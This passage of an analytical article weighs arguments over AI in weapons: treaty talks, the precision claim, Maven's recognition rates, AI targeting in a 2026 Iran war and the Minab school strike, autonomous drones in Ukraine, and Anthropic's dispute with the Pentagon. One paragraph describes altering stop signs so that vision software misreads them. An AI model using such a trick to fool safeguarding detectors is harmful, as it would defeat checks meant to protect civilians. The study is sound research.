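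The campaign's main demand was that governments agree to a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons in advance and requiring meaningful human control over the use of force. In the release, O'Sullivan said countries should ban weapons that select and engage targets without such control "to the same degree as biological and chemical ones".

After Google promised in 2018 not to design or deploy AI for use in weapons, the campaign also urged other companies to follow its example. Google dropped that promise in February 2025. Its reversal supports O'Sullivan's later view that companies' commitments cannot replace law.

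### Divided opinion among technology workers

Not everyone at Clarifai shared O'Sullivan's objections. Former employees told NPR that many people there felt comfortable working on Maven. Others resented the secrecy, and only some found the project morally troubling.

A wider survey shows a similar division. Baobao Zhang and colleagues, in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), questioned 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. The respondents were overwhelmingly opposed to researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but less opposed to other military uses, particularly logistics. That supports O'Sullivan's position on the weapons but not her refusal to do any dual-use work for the Pentagon. Someone who held the majority view on both questions could still accept a contract to label drone video, provided the software was used only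 for that. O'Sullivan asked in her letter whether any company could be sure its software would be limited in this way.

### Where the treaty talks stand

The treaty O'Sullivan described to Angwin in 2021 was narrower than a ban on all autonomy. It would require meaningful human control everywhere and prohibit the use of autonomous weapons against people or in inhabited areas. It would rule out attacks based on face recognition or ethnicity but allow supervised missile defenses. The treaty might still allow an autonomous weapon to attack an isolated weapons cache, one of Zeiler's example targets, as long as a person kept meaningful control.

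Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. By October 2019, 29 countries had called for a ban. The campaign blamed the lack of progress mainly on Russia and the United States. In 2021, O'Sullivan named China, Australia, Israel and India as well. China, however, has supported a ban on using the weapons, though not on researching them.

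She told Angwin that the campaign was starting to think about going outside the convention. Cluster munitions are a precedent, though she mistakenly said the convention had banned them. Supporters of a ban negotiated a separate treaty in 2008 after the convention's members failed to agree on one. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. A treaty on autonomous weapons reached the same way could set a norm, but it might not bind the countries most able to build them.

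The convention's members agreed in 2023 to have a group of experts draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference due in November 2026. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations in New York, outside the convention. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026.

As of early December 2026, no such treaty is in force. If the convention's members adopted a new protocol, it would take effect six months after 20 countries had accepted it. In an undated report, Stop Killer Robots, as the campaign now calls itself, blames the lack of robust regulation for harm to civilians in current conflicts. The campaign now also works on other military uses of AI, which include software like that Clarifai supplied to Maven.

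## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Zeiler and O'Sullivan disagreed about whether AI reduces harm to civilians, whether China's work on AI weapons justifies American work, and whether a supplier should limit how the military uses its software. There is much more evidence about civilian harm now than in 2019, though most of it concerns software that helps people choose targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) calls such software decision support and distinguishes it from weapons that can select or engage targets by themselves.

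Evidence about decision support only partly applies to autonomous weapons. If recognition software makes many mistakes, a weapon that relies on it without a person checking will probably make at least as many. But good results when a person checks the software do not show that a weapon would work well without that check.

### The steps of the precision argument

Zeiler claims that AI saves lives by making weapons more accurate. For this to be true, software must identify objects better than people do, better identification must lead to fewer wrong targets, and fewer wrong targets per attack must lead to fewer deaths overall.

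Even a very good detector can flag many wrong targets when real ones are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of armed people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If it scans 10,000 people, 100 of them armed, it flags 95 armed people and 99 unarmed ones, so more than half of the people it flags are unarmed. If half of the 10,000 were armed, it would flag 4,750 armed people and only 50 unarmed ones. A test score is therefore a poor guide to how many mistakes to expect in a village where almost everyone is a civilian.

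Checking helps a great deal. If a reviewer cleared nine out of ten of the unarmed people in the first case, about 10 would remain. But checking takes time, and the software's main attraction is speed.

A correct label does not make an attack lawful or wise either. An armed man may not be a fighter, as O'Sullivan pointed out, and a real tank may be parked beside a clinic. Better object recognition also does not settle how much force to use or how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that militaries are bringing AI into both decisions.

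Total deaths also depend on the number of attacks, as O'Sullivan argued about swarms. In a second illustration, AI cuts errors from 10 percent of strikes to 5 percent, but commanders who can find targets faster order 400 strikes instead of 100, so wrong strikes rise from 10 to 20. A supporter of AI could reply that if the commanders would have ordered 400 strikes anyway, the old error rate would have produced 40 wrong ones, so AI has prevented 20. The two sides disagree over whether AI causes the extra strikes and whether a faster campaign might end a war sooner.

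### A weapon that can only call off an attack

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, argue for what they call minimally-just AI, which avoids many of these difficulties. People would choose the target, as they do now, and send its details to the weapon. On its way to the target, the weapon would check for protected symbols such as a red cross, protected places and signs of surrender. If it found one that the people who chose the target had not expected, it would abort the attack.

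Galliott and Scholz contrast this with the "ethical governor", a prototype designed by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that would assess each proposed lethal action against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Such a system has to assess proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and they think it is more likely to introduce fatal errors of its own.

Their simpler weapon is attractive because its mistakes don't select new victims. If it misses a red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the AI. If it detects one that is not there, it calls off an attack that may have been lawful, which could lead to soldiers' deaths. The software can therefore be useful without being better than people. The danger is that commanders might come to rely on it and check less carefully themselves. One of the accidents they hope to prevent is a guided bomb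 hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses, which shows that even a bridge, one of Zeiler's easier targets, can be hard to judge.

An enemy might try to fool the weapon with false or disguised symbols. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that software read every one as a speed limit sign. The researchers had cropped the images by hand, which made the test less realistic. A second team used a detector, which has to find the sign in a wider scene before identifying it, and found that it recognized the altered signs every time. Galliott and Scholz accept that more research is needed.

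They also concede that neural networks could not match human reasoning in open environments such as conflict zones. AI has improved greatly since 2018, so that may no longer be true. But their article supports adding a safeguard to weapons that people aim, and gives little support to Zeiler's bolder claim that autonomous weapons would do better than weapons under human control.

### How well the software recognizes targets

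The best-known comparison of Maven with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Nordot's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's software did so about 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in snow. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the 60 percent figure was for good weather.

By those figures, the precision argument failed at its first step. But the figures are more than two years old, and how well software recognizes tanks is a poor guide to how well it tells fighters from civilians. No newer public comparison of this kind appears to exist. The Pentagon's inspector general completed an evaluation of Maven's integration into the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in February 2026, but it is classified. The public knows of it from documents such as the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation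 on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a memo issued under the department's secondary name, the Department of War.

Performance also varies with the setting. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book about Maven, reports that some models' success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. O'Sullivan had seen the same weakness at Clarifai.

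A person can compensate for this if the software's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, but it isn't always. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental system that was right only 25 percent of the time but was 90 percent confident in its answers. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result in 2021, called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. An operator who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would have missed most of those errors.

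In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones for Ukraine, says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. His company leaves the final decision to an operator to protect civilians. The figure is one manufacturer's estimate, but he has a commercial reason to give a higher one. He also thinks autonomy works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, which partly supports Zeiler's view.

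### Speed and checking in the Iran war

The United States used AI targeting on a far larger scale in its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, the military relied on the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of Project Maven, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. It also contains Claude, Anthropic's language model, which helps planners sort the information and rank targets.

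US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* reports that the Trump administration later put the total at 11,000. AI did not necessarily choose all of these targets. Livingstone reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, but a large air campaign also depends on aircraft, missiles and political decisions.

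Still, there is reason to think that AI raises the number of possible strikes. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterward. If attacks also rose fivefold, the error rate would have to fall by four-fifths to keep the number of wrong strikes the same. Processing a target doesn't mean attacking it, so these figures are an upper limit on what the software makes possible, and Manson's account doesn't show how many more strikes followed.

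She also said that people's ability to cross-check targets was eroding. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* is more favorable, concluding that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigor, partly because users can check the AI's labels. That is a reasonable account of what the system allows, but it doesn't show whether busy officers check the labels in wartime.

Congress heard testimony about this on September 16, 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn as telling the hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several systems would have enough time and information to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a military ethicist and former officer, thought lawmakers should worry less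 about how autonomous a system is and more about whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails, and whether anyone can audit it afterward. A small change in the input to a system that relies on statistical inference can produce a very different output.

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses, all from universities, research institutes or human rights groups. None represented the Pentagon or Palantir, the company that builds Maven. The witnesses explained well how human approval could become a formality, but they did not measure how often that happens.

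### What is known about the Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, according to the UN and Iranian officials whom Livingstone cites. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter.

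The New York Times (2026) reported on March 11 that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. Officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains how the data stayed out of date. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

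The public record does not establish whether Maven or Claude identified the school or ranked it as a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. In September, three Democratic senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on the outdated data, but the material they released did not independently establish this (IANS, *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, 2026). Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Three months later, lawmakers were still demanding that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026).

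"Accurate" can mean that a missile hits the point it was aimed at or that the target was correctly identified. In this strike, the missile appears to have gone where officers sent it, and the mistake was about what stood there. More accurate guidance would not have helped. Object-recognition software could have helped only if someone had used it to compare recent images with the old entry.

AI might do that well. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against a public service such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. The Minab school had its own website. Such a check would resemble the safeguard that Galliott and Scholz proposed, applied before launch. But AI that draws up or ranks targets from an old database can also pass on its errors faster than people can find them. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain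 on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that this happened at Minab, but the public evidence does not yet show that it was the cause.

People also made deadly targeting mistakes without this software. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls two US strikes in Afghanistan: one in 2015 that hit a medical facility and killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. So Minab alone cannot show that targeting with AI is worse than targeting without it. The Pentagon had also cut about 90 percent of the staff at its center for civilian protection, according to Livingstone, and had reduced Central Command's civilian casualty team from 10 people to one. A rise in civilian deaths might come from those cuts, from AI or from both.

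### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

There is much less evidence about weapons that attack without approval. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers in a test near Bakhmut about two years ago, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). If the account is true, the test shows that such weapons can kill. The ten drones were set to destroy everything they encountered, so the test does not show whether such weapons can spare civilians.

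Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage believe that operators sent the drone toward a gas station, where its AI chose the target itself at the end of the flight. The AI had apparently learned to recognize propane tanks. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded short of its target.

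This was a navigation failure, so it isn't direct evidence about recognition. But it does show that the precision argument depends on the attacker wanting to avoid civilians. A more accurate drone would have hit the propane tanks at a gas station, possibly with even worse results.

Settling the dispute about civilian harm would require the Pentagon to publish results for similar strikes with and without AI, including the civilians killed, the total number of strikes and how often reviewers rejected the software's suggestions. Autonomous weapons would need separate trials against an enemy who hides among civilians, with human operators tested under the same conditions. Until then, the evidence for AI as an extra check on human targeting is stronger than the evidence for Zeiler's claim about autonomous weapons.

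### Whether China's program justifies an American one

Zeiler was right that China was pursuing military AI. James Mulvenon, a specialist on the Chinese military, made its use of AI a main subject of his Senate testimony (Mulvenon, 2025, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

He told senators that the Chinese army wants to move beyond an "informatized" force, and AI is central to that plan. But China building something is not enough reason for the United States to build it too.

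For that conclusion to hold, autonomous weapons must also give an advantage that defenses or supervised weapons could not match, and American restraint must have no effect on China. If each country would rather have the weapons whatever the other does, restraint by one achieves nothing, and only a treaty that both can verify would help. If each would prefer that neither had them, and builds them mainly out of fear of the other, an American program makes a Chinese one more likely. Zeiler assumed something like the first situation, while O'Sullivan's comparison with the Cold War fits the second.

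The Zaporizhzhia attack supports Zeiler's belief that rivals will go ahead with autonomous weapons, although the rival in that case was Russia. It also suggests that a technological lead may not last. The drone carried a small Nvidia computer that is not sold in Russia but is available from resellers, according to Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026). American work on such technology can help the countries it is supposed to deter.

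A program justified by competition with China also gets used against other countries. The Pentagon's largest known use of AI targeting has been against Iran, a much weaker opponent. Anyone who accepts Zeiler's argument still has to justify each use of the technology separately.

Chinese procurement records and military planning documents could show whether Beijing speeds up in response to American programs or follows its own schedule. Realistic exercises could test whether a force with supervised weapons and good countermeasures loses to an autonomous one. It would also matter whether inspectors could verify a ban, which would be difficult because a software update may be enough to turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

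### Whether a supplier can limit military use

Project Maven continued after Google left in 2018, and Palantir took over the work (Defense One, 2026). Google dropped its weapons promise in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. By May 2026, Google was one of eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

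Anthropic tried to keep working for the military without letting the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and in late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model. Hours later, Central Command used it in the strikes on Iran because replacing it would take months (Olson 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*). In September the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work to other companies' models by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

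So even a supplier the military could not quickly replace had leverage for only about seven months. Clarifai, a small company selling the Pentagon the same software it sold to everyone else, would probably have had less. The dispute also shows how narrow a limit on autonomous weapons can be. Claude could help rank targets in Iran without breaching it, because people still made the decisions.

Whether suppliers should set such limits is partly a question of values. Defenders of the Pentagon can say that elected officials, not executives, should decide how the country fights. On the other side, suppliers often know best where their software fails, and until Congress acts, their contracts may contain the only firm limits. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress in June that federal law does not clearly restrict weapons that select and kill people without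 real human control.

Evidence could settle the practical half of the dispute. The contracts would show which limits the Pentagon has accepted, and audits of classified systems would show whether it kept to them. It would also help to know whether suppliers that refuse are replaced by less reliable ones, since refusing on ethical grounds could then put more civilians at risk.
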